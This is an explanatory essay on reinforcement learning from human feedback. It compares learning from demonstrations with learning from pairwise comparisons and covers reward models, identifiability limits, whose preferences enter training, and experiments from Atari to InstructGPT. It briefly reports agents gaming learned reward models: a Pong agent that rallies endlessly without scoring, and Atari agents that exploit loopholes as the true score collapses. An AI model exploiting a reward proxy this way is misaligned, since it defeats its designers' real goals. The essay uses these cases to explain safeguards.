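# Teaching human values to AI through comparisons, and who provides the labels

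## How systems learn values from demonstrations and from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of the systems' output. Researchers developed it on simulated robots and Atari games, then applied it to language models, programs that produce text by predicting one small piece (a token) after another. It became widely known through OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. Lambert (2026) attributes ChatGPT's success to RLHF in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers use RLHF for behaviour, such as tact, that nobody can write out as a rule. *Labellers*, most of them paid workers, supply the judgements. The *designers*, the researchers or company behind the system, choose the labellers, write their instructions and train the system. The labellers' preferences partly determine what the system treats as a good answer.

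Lambert gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot that they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. One reply briskly says the user will manage and tells them to practise, sleep and stop worrying. Another acknowledges the stress, then suggests a single practice run, one or two points to get across, and rest. Neither reply contains a falsehood, and their practical advice is much the same. They differ in how much comfort they offer, and reasonable people disagree about how much a stranger in distress wants from a machine.

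A person could teach the system how to answer in two ways. They could write the reply they think it should have given. This is a *demonstration*, an example of the wanted behaviour for the system to learn from. Or they could read the two replies and pick one, which is a *comparison*, a judgement that one output is better than another.

### What a system can learn from demonstrations

A system can learn directly from demonstrations by imitating them. For language models, the standard method is *supervised fine-tuning*. Designers take a model that has already learned to predict ordinary text, give it prompts paired with human replies, and adjust it to make each successive token of the human reply more probable. This procedure does not mark any reply as bad. Lambert points out that training on comparisons works on whole replies and also shows the model what to avoid.

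Demonstrations can also serve as evidence of what a person wants. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, uses them this way. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and learns to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that a formula, called the reward function, assigns to each action in each situation. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from an expert's actions and looks for the reward function under which those actions would be best. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of an expert who supplies routes through a city. An imitating system copies the turns, while an inverse method tries to work out what made the routes worth taking. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes Ng and Russell's view that a reward function "often provides a much more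 parsimonious description of behavior". A reward function can also guide a car on roads where the expert never drove.

Many reward functions fit the same behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives three reasons. A reward that is equal everywhere makes every action optimal, including the expert's. Rescaling a reward does not change the behaviour it leads to. And two different rewards may lead to the same behaviour in all the situations observed. A driver who always takes the river road may care about time or about the view, and if the river road is both the fastest and the prettiest, more trips on the same map will not show which. Similarly, a labeller who writes the warm reply may value kindness, or may think that calm people give better presentations.

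### Why researchers turned to comparisons

Demonstrations, in either use, need a person who can do the task. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted a method for tasks where people can recognise the right behaviour but not necessarily perform it. Their example was a robot with many joints and a body quite unlike a human one. Few people could steer it through the right movements, but anyone can see whether it has fallen over. Participants in the user study of *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) had a milder version of this problem, and one of them wrote, "I had a hard time controlling the robot."

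Christiano and colleagues also wanted non-experts to be able to teach, using little human time. Reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and no one could watch and grade all of it. So they asked people about a small sample of the behaviour, less than one per cent in their experiments, and used the answers to fit a *reward model*, which gives any output a single score. The reward model then did the grading for the rest of the training.

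Another reason they asked for comparisons instead of marks out of ten was that people found it much easier to be consistent when choosing between two video clips than when scoring a single clip. This doesn't show whether judgements are better than demonstrations.

The argument that people cannot demonstrate the desired behaviour has much less force for chatbots than for robots, because most labellers could write a decent reply to the panicking speaker. Lambert relies on a weaker claim, that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one, and calls it an intuition. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, say instead that people are far better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at articulating it formally. This is plausible, but labellers who write demonstrations don't have to articulate anything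 formally either, so it counts against hand-written reward functions without settling the choice between demonstrations and comparisons. Some outputs are also hard to judge, and Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, mention summaries of whole books as something that people find difficult to evaluate directly.

### The training procedure, step by step

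In practice, designers have mostly used demonstrations and comparisons together. The recipe Lambert treats as canonical is the one Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a 2022 language model. They hired about 40 contractors as labellers. They first fine-tuned GPT-3, an existing language model, to imitate demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. The later stages of training started from this fine-tuned model.

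Next they sampled four to nine replies to each prompt and had a labeller rank them. This was an efficient way to collect data, since a ranking of four replies contains six comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36. The comparison data covered about 33,000 prompts.

Next, to build the reward model, the designers took a fine-tuned language model, replaced its final layer so that it produced one number instead of text, and trained it to give higher numbers to the replies that labellers had preferred. The reward model could then score replies that no labeller had seen. The method depends on this extrapolation, which can go wrong.

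The last step trains the *policy*, which is the system itself, seen as a rule for choosing outputs. The policy receives a prompt and writes a reply, the reward model scores the reply, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the tokens of high-scoring replies more probable. No person labels anything at this stage. Leaving out some refinements, the quantity to maximise is, on average over prompts and replies:

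score of the reply − β × ln(probability of the reply under the policy ÷ its probability under the starting model)

The second term penalises the policy for drifting away from the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Designers need the penalty because the reward model only approximates the labellers' judgments, and there is little reason to trust it on outputs unlike those the labellers compared. When Christiano and colleagues fitted a reward model only to comparisons from early in training, it was a poor approximation, and their agent in the video game Pong sometimes learned to keep the ball in play endlessly without scoring. Designers can also repeat the cycle by collecting new comparisons of the current policy's outputs and fitting a new reward model to them.

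Direct preference optimisation, a method from 2023, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the policy directly on the same kind of comparisons.

Much has changed around this recipe since 2022. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert describes RLHF as one part of a longer series of training stages, alongside reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Many teams now also use *AI feedback*, in which a language model makes the comparisons instead of a person. Outsiders do not know how the developers of the latest models balance human and AI labels.

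### What the fitted score means

To turn choices into scores, designers generally use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that statisticians published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies, then

probability that a labeller prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Christiano and colleagues compare the scores learned from comparisons to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings gives the chance that one player beats the other. Because only the difference matters, adding ten to every score would not change any prediction.

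Suppose designers collect 100 answers about the panicking speaker, and 80 favour the warm reply, A. The odds are 4 to 1, and the gap that fits them is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln 4, or about 1.39. With 60 answers for A the gap would be ln 1.5, about 0.41, and with 50 it would be zero. The formula also predicts results for pairs that nobody has compared. If A beats B in 80 per cent of answers and B beats a third reply, C, in 80 per cent, the odds multiply to 16 to 1, and the formula predicts that A will beat C in about 94 per cent of answers.

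The penalty strength β determines how strongly this gap in scores affects the policy, and so how varied its replies remain. In the idealised case where training reaches the exact optimum, the policy's probability for a reply is proportional to the starting model's probability times e^(score ÷ β). If the starting model writes A and B equally often and β is 1, the trained policy writes A four times as often as B, which happens to match the labellers' preferences. If β is one third, the ratio becomes 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1. The brisk reply, which 20 in 100 labellers wanted, then makes up fewer than 2 in 100 outputs. Halpern and colleagues warn more generally that a small difference in scores can shift a great deal of probability when the penalty is weak.

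Whether that is a loss depends on why the answers split 80 to 20. A gap of ln 4 can come from one person who wavers, choosing A four times out of five. It can also come from a hundred people of whom 80 always want warmth and 20 never do, or from 60 who want warmth and 40 who have no preference and, forced to choose, toss a coin. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that no analysis of anonymous forced choices can distinguish such cases, however many answers the designers collect.

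Saravanan and colleagues show that asking the same person about the same pair twice helps to distinguish these cases. The waverer contradicts their own earlier answer 32 per cent of the time, as often as two such waverers would disagree with each other. In the divided population, nobody contradicts themselves, but two people drawn at random still disagree about 32 per cent of the time. An option to abstain would reveal the people who choose at random. The proof relies on a simplified model of how people answer, and they tested it only on artificial data, but the basic point needs little more than the arithmetic above.

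Standard practice is not set up to distinguish a person who wavers from a population that is divided. Ouyang and colleagues report that, to save money, they had only one contractor label most comparisons. Christiano and colleagues let people mark two clips as equally good or impossible to compare, but they left the incomparable pairs out of the data and assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. Averaging does little harm when one person wavers, but when a population is divided, it means that some people consistently get the reply they would have rejected. Halpern and colleagues argue that fitting one score to a divided population amounts to holding a vote under a rule that the designers may not know they have chosen.

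### Whose wishes enter the training

Ouyang and colleagues are unusually direct about whose preferences they trained their model to follow. They name their labellers first, but add that their own preferences also influenced the model, because they wrote the labelling instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They put helpfulness to the user first during training, but asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A labeller who followed both sets of instructions might well have ranked the same two replies in opposite orders.

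Users have less influence. OpenAI's customers wrote many of the prompts the model practised on, but the labellers had to guess what each customer meant and could not see where the reply would be used. The user who is panicking about a presentation never gets to say which reply helped. "User" is also ambiguous when one company builds a product on another's model. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a customer who wants people to spend as much time as possible on its platform, which those people may not want.

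People who are affected by the system but never use it, such as a tenant whose landlord has it write a complaint about them, are not consulted at any step. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that when text mainly affects a minority group, designers might give more weight to labellers from that group. This requires having hired labellers from that group.

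## What theory says one person's comparisons can reveal

Even if a single labeller answered every question, so that designers had no disagreement to resolve, they would still have to work out what she values from what she picks. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat demonstrations and comparisons as the same kind of evidence for this purpose. In both, a person picks one option from a set and tends to pick options with a high reward. When she compares two replies, the set contains only those two. When she writes a reply, she implicitly chooses from every reply she could have written. In either case,

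probability of choosing an option = e^(k × its reward) ÷ the sum of e^(k × reward) over all options in the set

The number k measures how reliably she picks the best option. When k is zero she picks at random, and when it is high she almost always picks the best. With two options and k equal to 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

### One demonstration or several comparisons

Suppose a reply's reward is a weighted sum of its accuracy and its brevity, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Each possible set of values is then a pair of weights, which can be plotted as a point on a plane. If the labeller prefers reply A to reply B and makes no mistakes, her weights must give A the higher total. The weights that would make the two replies tie form a straight line through the origin, and her answer rules out everything on one side of it. The first comparison removes exactly half of the plane. Later ones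 may remove much less of what remains, and a choice between two options never gives more than one bit of information. A demonstration implies that the chosen reply is at least as good as every alternative, so it imposes many such constraints at once.

Suppose a labeller weighs accuracy three times as much as brevity, and the designers want to find this ratio. She prefers a reply with accuracy 0.9 and brevity 0.2 to one with accuracy 0.6 and brevity 0.8. She has given up 0.6 of brevity for 0.3 of accuracy, so the ratio must exceed 2. She also prefers a reply with accuracy 0.7 and brevity 0.5 to one with accuracy 0.8 and brevity 0.1. Here she has given up 0.1 of accuracy for 0.4 of brevity, so the ratio must be below 4.

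If she writes the reply herself and can produce any combination of accuracy and brevity whose squares add up to 1, the best reply by her own standards is (0.95, 0.32). Its accuracy and brevity are in the same ratio as her weights, about 3 to 1, so the designers can learn that ratio from this one demonstration.

But suppose she doesn't know the subject well enough to get accuracy above 0.8. She writes (0.8, 0.6), and designers who believe she could have written anything on the circle wrongly infer a ratio of 1.33. If they knew about her limit, they would conclude only that the ratio is at least 1.33, since anyone who cared more about accuracy would also stop at 0.8. Jeon and colleagues warn that designers can be wrong about the set of options behind a demonstration, because nobody observes it. A comparison could expose the mistake here, because someone with a ratio of 1.33 would have preferred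 (0.6, 0.8) to (0.9, 0.2), and she chose the opposite.

A system with no skill cap, trained on the false ratio, would copy her reply of (0.8, 0.6). By her own weights that reply is worth 3.0, about 5 per cent less than the best available reply's 3.16. A system trained on any ratio between 2 and 4 would lose about 1 per cent at most. Two comparisons therefore lead to a better reply than the capped demonstration does, but neither method does better than a demonstration by someone who can do the task.

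Each comparison carries little information, which becomes a problem in real tasks because they have more than two features. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık (2022) has the robot choose the questions whose answers it expects to be most informative. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that fairly few comparisons can suffice in principle if people also state how strongly they prefer one option and if the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Designers usually don't know whether the reward has this form, so they need many more comparisons. Jeon and colleagues tried letting an algorithm pick the more informative type of feedback at each point. In the environments they tested, demonstrations were better early on, when the algorithm had little information about the reward, and comparisons were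 better later for fine-tuning.

### What unlimited answers leave open

Even if a labeller compares as many pairs as the designers like and the formula describes her choices exactly, her answers cannot determine the reward's zero point, because the formula uses only differences in reward. This is harmless when choosing between replies to the same prompt, but it can be disastrous in a task whose length can vary. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that loses one point for every step it takes to reach a goal. If two points are added to every step, the agent gains a point each time it moves, so its best plan is never to reach the goal. A person who prefers whichever clip contains more reward would make the same choices between clips of equal length under both rewards.

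Learned scores may also have several unknown zero points. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that these scores are comparable only between items connected by similar comparisons. A labeller who compares poems only with poems and emails only with emails never reveals whether she prefers a good poem to a good email.

Her comparisons also can't separate the scale of the reward from her reliability. Weights of (3, 1) with k equal to 1 predict exactly the same answers as weights of (6, 2) with k equal to one half. Her mistakes do reveal the relative sizes of her preferences, because under the formula she errs more often when two options are close. If she never erred, her answers would reveal only the order in which she ranks the options. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that noisy comparisons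 can therefore reveal more than noiseless ones.

Knowing how a person ranks outcomes is not enough to choose for her when outcomes are uncertain. In an example from Knox and colleagues, an agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of losing 10 and winning some other amount. The gamble is worth taking if the win is worth 11 but not if it is worth 9. In both cases, a person who compares outcomes without error ranks the win above the safe option and the safe option above the loss, so the agent cannot work out from her answers whether to gamble. If she made errors, their rates would show how strongly she prefers one outcome to another, but Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends heavily on the precise form of the noise in her answers and on unlimited data. Strengths of preference also matter when designers combine several people's answers.

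Comparisons also reveal nothing about a feature that is the same for both options in every pair. If both replies in each pair are equally polite, politeness cancels out and any weight on it fits the data. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to get past a rug to reach a goal. A person who compares two paths that both reach the goal tells the robot something about the rug but nothing about the goal. A demonstrated path carries information about the goal because the person could have chosen a path that never gets there.

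This limit matters most when a system moves to a new setting. Skalse and colleagues prove that even if people compare every piece of behaviour possible in the training environment, their comparisons don't constrain the reward for anything impossible there. If such a thing becomes possible later, its learned reward is whatever value the learning method happened to assign.

Demonstrations have these problems too. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a theorem that no amount of expert behaviour can rule out shifts in the reward that depend on the situation. For example, a robot that gains 10 points for entering a room and loses 10 for leaving it has no new reason to go in. In Skalse and colleagues' ordering, noisy comparisons of every possible piece of behaviour leave the reward less ambiguous than demonstrations do. They also find that most of this ambiguity does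 no harm if the system only needs the best behaviour in the environment where it learned. The ambiguity left by noiseless comparisons can do harm even then, for the reason the gamble illustrates.

### Values or mistakes

All of this assumes that the formula describes how the person chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They use the word *planner* for whatever turns a person's wants into actions, including her biases. Observers see only the actions and have to infer both the wants and the planner. A man who loses at chess every night may want to win but choose his moves badly, or he may want to lose and choose them well. For any behaviour and any set of wants, there is some planner that would produce that behaviour from those wants. Watching him in more situations need not help, because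 a suitable planner can account for his behaviour there as well.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that a person's values cannot be identified by choosing the simplest explanation of her behaviour, as scientists often do when several explanations fit equally well. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation. By this measure, three absurd explanations of any person are only slightly longer than a description of the behaviour itself: she wants nothing and merely acts as she does; she wants to do exactly what she does, and succeeds perfectly; or she wants to avoid everything she does, and fails perfectly. A realistic explanation is probably longer because it must also specify which biases affect her, when and how strongly, although they argue for this and do not prove it. In addition, for any realistic explanation there is one of similar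 length with all her values reversed.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring values requires *normative assumptions* about what people want or what counts as sensible behaviour, and that observation alone cannot supply these assumptions. They don't think the task is hopeless. People infer one another's wants all the time and often agree, which suggests that they share such assumptions.

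The argument still applies to comparisons, even though they take far less planning than writing a reply and the skill cap that distorted the labeller's demonstration did not affect them. Weights of (3, 1) with k equal to 1 produce the same answers as weights of (−3, −1) with k equal to −1, which describe a person who likes inaccurate, long-winded replies and reliably picks the one she likes less. Designers rule out the second description by assuming that k is positive. They have good grounds for this, since they asked the labeller to pick the better reply, but they cannot confirm it from her answers alone.

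Systematic errors are harder to dismiss. If a labeller keeps choosing the more confident reply, she may value confidence or mistake it for accuracy. Designers who correct for the habit have decided it is a mistake, and have put some of their own judgement into the reward.

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives a version of the problem specific to comparisons. In Xing's model,

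log odds of choosing A over B = default + attention × (value of A − value of B)

Value here means what the person would conclude after taking everything relevant into account. Attention is how much of the difference between two replies she notices, and the default covers influences such as the order of the replies or a familiar format. Xing proves that for any values and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces her answers exactly. If designers can rule out defaults, her more frequent choice in each pair reveals which reply she values more, but not by how much. An even split may mean that the two replies are equally good, that one contains a serious error that takes ten minutes to find, or that she has no opinion.

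Uneven attention can even put the fitted scores in the wrong order. Xing takes three replies, A, B and C, with true values of 2, 1 and 0. Suppose the labeller picks A 60 per cent of the time against either B or C, but picks B over C 88 per cent of the time, because the flaw in C is obvious only next to B. She favours the better reply in every pair. Yet if she sees the pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B above A, because it uses one set of scores for all three pairs and B's large margin over C raises B's score. A larger model or more answers of the same kind would not recover the true values, since many sets of values fit the answers equally well. Demonstrations have a similar weakness. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that a model with a false assumption can fit behaviour perfectly and still yield the wrong reward.

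It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Xing analysed 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a platform where people choose between the outputs of two language models, and rejected the hypothesis that a single score per model could explain them. But the misfit was small. About 4.2 per cent of the variation in log odds could not be represented by any set of scores, compared with an average of 2.5 per cent from chance alone. The votes also came from many people and covered many prompts, so pooling them could have produced the pattern without any lapse of attention.

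### What people judge when they compare behaviour

Researchers also disagree about what quantity a person has in mind when she compares. Labellers who teach robots or game-playing agents usually see short clips from a longer task. Christiano and colleagues, like most of the researchers who followed them, assumed that people prefer the clip in which the agent collects more reward. Knox and colleagues think that people judge the quality of the decisions, and they measure this by *regret*. For tasks without chance events,

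regret = value of the starting position − (reward collected in the clip + value of the final position)

The value of a position is the total reward that the best possible behaviour would collect from there. The agent that loses a point per step now starts five steps from its goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. It collects −2 in both, so a person who judged by collected reward would be indifferent. The regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 in the first clip and −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 in the second. Under the regret model, a person picks the first clip about 98 per cent of the time.

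Knox and colleagues also describe a car speeding towards a brick wall that it has not yet hit, and another that escapes a crash with a scrape. The collected-reward model rates the first car higher because it counts only what has happened so far. They proved that, with unlimited comparisons, the regret model lets designers recover the best behaviours, including in cases where the collected-reward model does not.

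To see which model describes people better, the researchers recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants learned the rules of a delivery-van game with rewards in dollars, then compared short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Coin-flipping would give a prediction error of 0.69, compared with 0.62 for the collected-reward model and 0.57 for the regret model. With small amounts of data, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often, but with larger amounts both models did well.

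This is decent evidence that people look beyond the reward collected in a clip, but the participants already knew what counted as success. A person who has to decide what a good reply is may judge differently. The regret model also assumes that she can recognise the best action, which is doubtful in a field she doesn't know. People might also be able to judge either the outcome or the decision. They could approve of someone winning the lottery or disapprove of that person buying the ticket, and Knox and colleagues suspect that training or interface design could push them towards one or the other. If so, the designers' instructions partly determine what a comparison means.

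Designers who choose the wrong model of how people judge misread what they have learned. A follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), considers the case where people judge by regret but designers assume they judge by collected reward. The fitted function then measures how good each action is relative to the best one available, and the designers mistake it for the reward.

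The two models largely agree for a single chatbot reply. Knox and colleagues show that the models agree when both options start from the same point, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. Two complete replies to one prompt meet these conditions if nothing comes after them, but not if the conversation continues. For example, a labeller who looks only at the exchange so far may like a warm first reply to the panicking speaker, while another may ask whether it leaves the speaker any readier to practise.

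### Asking for more than a preference between two

Asking different questions can close some of these gaps. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that comparisons of pairs cannot reveal whether a person's valuations of different options rise and fall together, and recommends asking for the best of three. Suppose a person's taste varies from day to day, and she is shown two almost identical warm replies and one brisk one. Every pair could split 50–50 whether her liking for the two warm replies always moves together or her valuations of all three are independent. But when she sees all three at once, she picks the brisk reply half the time if her liking for the warm ones moves together, and a third of the time if her valuations are independent.

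Another remedy adds questions about one reply at a time. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) models a reply's value as a bell curve and proves that comparisons of pairs cannot determine both the curve's average and its spread. Asking whether the reply meets each of two fixed standards can determine both. Suppose "acceptable" means a value above 0 and "excellent" means a value above 1. If a reply counts as acceptable 84 per cent of the time and excellent 50 per cent of the time, its average is 1 and its spread (standard deviation) is also 1. The two standards supply the zero point and the scale that comparisons lack, but they require the less consistent absolute judgements that Christiano and colleagues avoided. A milder option follows from the analysis by Skalse and colleagues, in which comparing a piece of behaviour with an empty one helps to fix the zero point.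 For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent would be asking whether a reply is better than none.

Designers can also record how long a person takes to answer. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A single answer carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer and almost none about how much closer. Response time carried about 0.035 bits per judgement about how much closer. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were tied and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. *ResponseRank* builds information about preference strength into the reward model, although its scores still have no fixed zero point. Judging tilted bars is much simpler than judging chatbot replies, where a labeller may be slow simply because the text is long.

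## Experiments that set comparisons against demonstrations

In theory, a demonstration carries more information than a comparison, but it misleads designers when the person demonstrating cannot do the task as well as she would like. Experiments could show whether the extra information outweighs this problem in practice. A fair experiment would give the same people equal time to demonstrate and to compare, train two systems on the results in the same way, and ask strangers to judge the systems. None of the best-known experiments meets this standard, often because the system that learned from comparisons had already learned from demonstrations.

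### Robots and video games

Christiano and colleagues used no demonstrations. They took tasks that already had a score, hid the score from the agent, and tested how well it could do with only a person's comparisons. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then watched pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds and took three to five seconds to judge each pair. On eight simulated robot tasks, the agent did nearly as well with 700 comparisons as ordinary reinforcement learning did with the true score, although its progress was less steady. The researchers used 5,500 comparisons for each of seven Atari games. The experiments took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

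The researchers also had a program answer the questions by picking the clip with the higher score. On the robot tasks, human answers ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient. On most of the Atari games, human answers worked about as well as the same number of program answers or slightly worse, and often only as well as 40 per cent fewer program answers. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In Space Invaders and Breakout, the agent trained on the program's answers never matched one trained on the true score, even though those answers were faultless.

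Human comparisons sometimes worked better than the score. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that explores at random seldom overtakes another car, so the score gives it little to learn from. Labellers tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, and the agent learned more from them than from the score. On a robot task called Ant, training on people's answers worked better than training on the program's, apparently because the researchers had asked people to favour clips in which the robot stood upright. In both cases the labellers' answers showed how to reach the goal as well as what it was.

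Christiano and colleagues then turned to behaviour for which no score existed. They used 900 comparisons, in less than an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do repeated backflips and land upright each time. Another simulated robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. Comparisons look most attractive for behaviour like this, but the researchers gave the feedback themselves, so the backflip result does not show that people outside the team could have taught it.

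To find out which parts of the method mattered, the researchers removed one part at a time, using the program's answers. With single frames instead of clips, the agent would have needed many more comparisons to do as well. The researchers had been choosing pairs on which several reward models disagreed, hoping to learn more from each answer, but in some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random. They also tried fitting the reward model to each clip's exact score. Comparisons worked much better than scores on the robot tasks, but neither was consistently better on Atari. Human inconsistency cannot explain the difference, because a program supplied the scores. The researchers think the size of the rewards varied too much for the model to predict exact totals well.

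A year later, several of the same researchers reintroduced demonstrations. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on nine games using demonstrations alone, comparisons alone, or both (*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, 2018). The agent given both first imitated an expert's games, then practised using rewards from a model fitted to up to 6,800 comparisons. It beat pure imitation in at least seven of the nine games.

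An agent trained only on comparisons made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two games that require a lot of exploration. Labellers can only choose between clips of what the agent already does, and an agent that moves at random in these games does almost nothing useful. In Q*bert, 1,100 comparisons combined with demonstrations gave better results than 6,800 comparisons alone. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

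The demonstrations also passed on the expert's weaknesses. The Enduro expert was a fairly poor player, and adding that expert's demonstrations made the agent worse. In Breakout, the expert never used the strong tactic of tunnelling behind the wall of bricks, and the agent's score fell when the researchers automatically labelled the expert's clips as better than the agent's early play. Pure imitation had a further handicap, which has little to do with how well demonstrations show what people want. The imitating agent only copied recorded games, while the others practised for 50 million steps.

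Most of the comparisons again came from a program. When contractors supplied them, the agent did clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors marked down clips in which the character died, but the game's score does not penalise dying. Ibarz and colleagues attribute the failure partly to this mismatch and partly to the game's sensitivity to labelling errors. Evaluating the agent by the game's score treats both the mismatch and the errors as faults in the labels, even though it is reasonable to want the character to stay alive.

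The researchers also took finished reward models from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. In three games the new agents found loopholes, and the predicted reward rose while the real score collapsed. Such exploits did not persist when labellers kept comparing the agent's latest play, because they could mark down an exploit soon after it appeared. People who record demonstrations in advance cannot respond in this way to what the system starts doing later.

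Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, used demonstrations to narrow the search and comparisons to refine it. Their method, DemPref, assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. A person first steers a robot through the task, and the designers treat her demonstration as imperfect evidence about the weights. Before she answers any question,

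probability of a set of weights ∝ e^(β × reward of the demonstration under those weights)

where β stands for how well they think she can demonstrate (it is not the penalty strength in RLHF). The labeller who could not get accuracy above 0.8 shows how this helps. Her reply of (0.8, 0.6) would make a ratio of 1.33 between accuracy and brevity the most probable, but would leave higher ratios possible. Her two comparisons would then shift most of the probability to ratios between 2 and 4, where the true one lies.

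In the full version of DemPref, the person ranks her own demonstration alongside two new movements that the algorithm generated. Her favourite replaces the demonstration in the next question, so every question includes at least one sensible option.

In simulations, DemPref learned the reward more efficiently than a method that used comparisons alone. Fifteen people then used it to train a real robot arm to reach for things, which took about half an hour. They rated the arm's behavior as closer to what they wanted than that of a robot trained by inverse reinforcement learning on demonstrations, and they preferred training with DemPref. The arm was awkward to steer, though, which put demonstrations at a disadvantage.

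Even a skilled demonstration can mislead, because people may not want a machine to act as they do. Palan and colleagues cite research in which people did not want an autonomous car to drive as aggressively as they drive themselves. A car that copied such a driver perfectly would be too aggressive for that driver. Asking the driver to compare two ways the car could drive avoids this problem.

### Summaries and instructions

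People can demonstrate a writing task without having to steer anything. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used posts from Reddit, where writers often add a short summary to their posts. They treated these summaries as demonstrations and trained language models to imitate them on about 123,000 posts. They then hired labellers to compare pairs of summaries, and used the comparisons to train these models further with RLHF. They released about 65,000 of the comparisons.

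Labellers preferred a small comparison-trained model's summaries to those by the Reddit writers 61 per cent of the time. They preferred the summaries of a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the writers, 43 per cent of the time. On a seven-point scale, labellers gave the top score to 45 per cent of the summaries from a larger comparison-trained model, compared with 20 per cent of those from an imitation-trained model of the same size and 23 per cent of those by the Reddit writers.

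Summaries improved most in how much of the post they covered. For a post by a nervous young man about to go on his first date, the comparison-trained model mentioned that the date was tomorrow and that he would be cycling to the beach, while the imitating model left out both details. Fuller summaries tend to be longer, and length accounted for about a third of the gap between the two larger models. After a correction for length, labellers still preferred the larger comparison-trained model's summaries to the Reddit writers' own about 65 per cent of the time. That model also summarised news articles nearly as well as a model trained on news summaries, despite having had no such training.

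This is strong evidence that the whole procedure produced better summaries by the researchers' standard, but much weaker evidence that comparisons express that standard better than demonstrations do. Stiennon and colleagues wanted summaries that would inform somebody who could not see the post. The Reddit writers had no such instruction, and their summaries appeared with the post. The demonstrations and the comparisons therefore came from different people with different aims, which could explain some of the 18-point gap.

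The InstructGPT study comes closer to a fair test because the same team of contractors wrote the demonstrations and ranked the outputs, so different aims are a less likely explanation for any gap between the two methods. Ouyang and colleagues report that labellers preferred InstructGPT to a baseline trained only on demonstrations 73.4 per cent of the time. But InstructGPT was trained on rankings as well as demonstrations, so it benefited from more human work. The result doesn't show what the labellers would have achieved by spending the extra time on more or better demonstrations.

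The source of the demonstrations also mattered a great deal. When Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, the resulting models beat the same baseline only 29.8 and 26.8 per cent of the time. Replacing the contractors' demonstrations with public ones therefore lowered the win rate by about as much as adding comparisons had raised it. This is unsurprising, because the public collections contain tasks unlike most of what OpenAI's customers asked for. A poor result for one set of demonstrations should not, then, count against demonstrations in general.

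### When a few demonstrations did better

The clearest evidence for demonstrations concerns personal style. In *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) tried to make a language model write like a particular person from fewer than ten examples. Their method, DITTO, first fine-tunes the model briefly on the examples. The model then attempts the same tasks. The researchers assume that the person would prefer her own text to every attempt, and that later versions of the model produce better attempts than earlier ones. DITTO trains the model on these assumed preferences using direct preference optimisation, and the cycle repeats.

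One of the researchers tested DITTO against real comparisons by writing four demonstrations and labelling 500 pairs of outputs. Training on 500 comparisons brought no improvement when the pairs came from the original model. Even when the pairs came from a model that had already learned from the demonstrations, 500 were too few to match DITTO.

A good theoretical explanation is that if both emails in a pair are in the model's stock style, choosing between them reveals very little about how she would write. Her own email supplies the missing alternative. Comparisons help only once the model can produce something close to what she wants. Similarly, the Atari labellers could not reward exploration that never happened.

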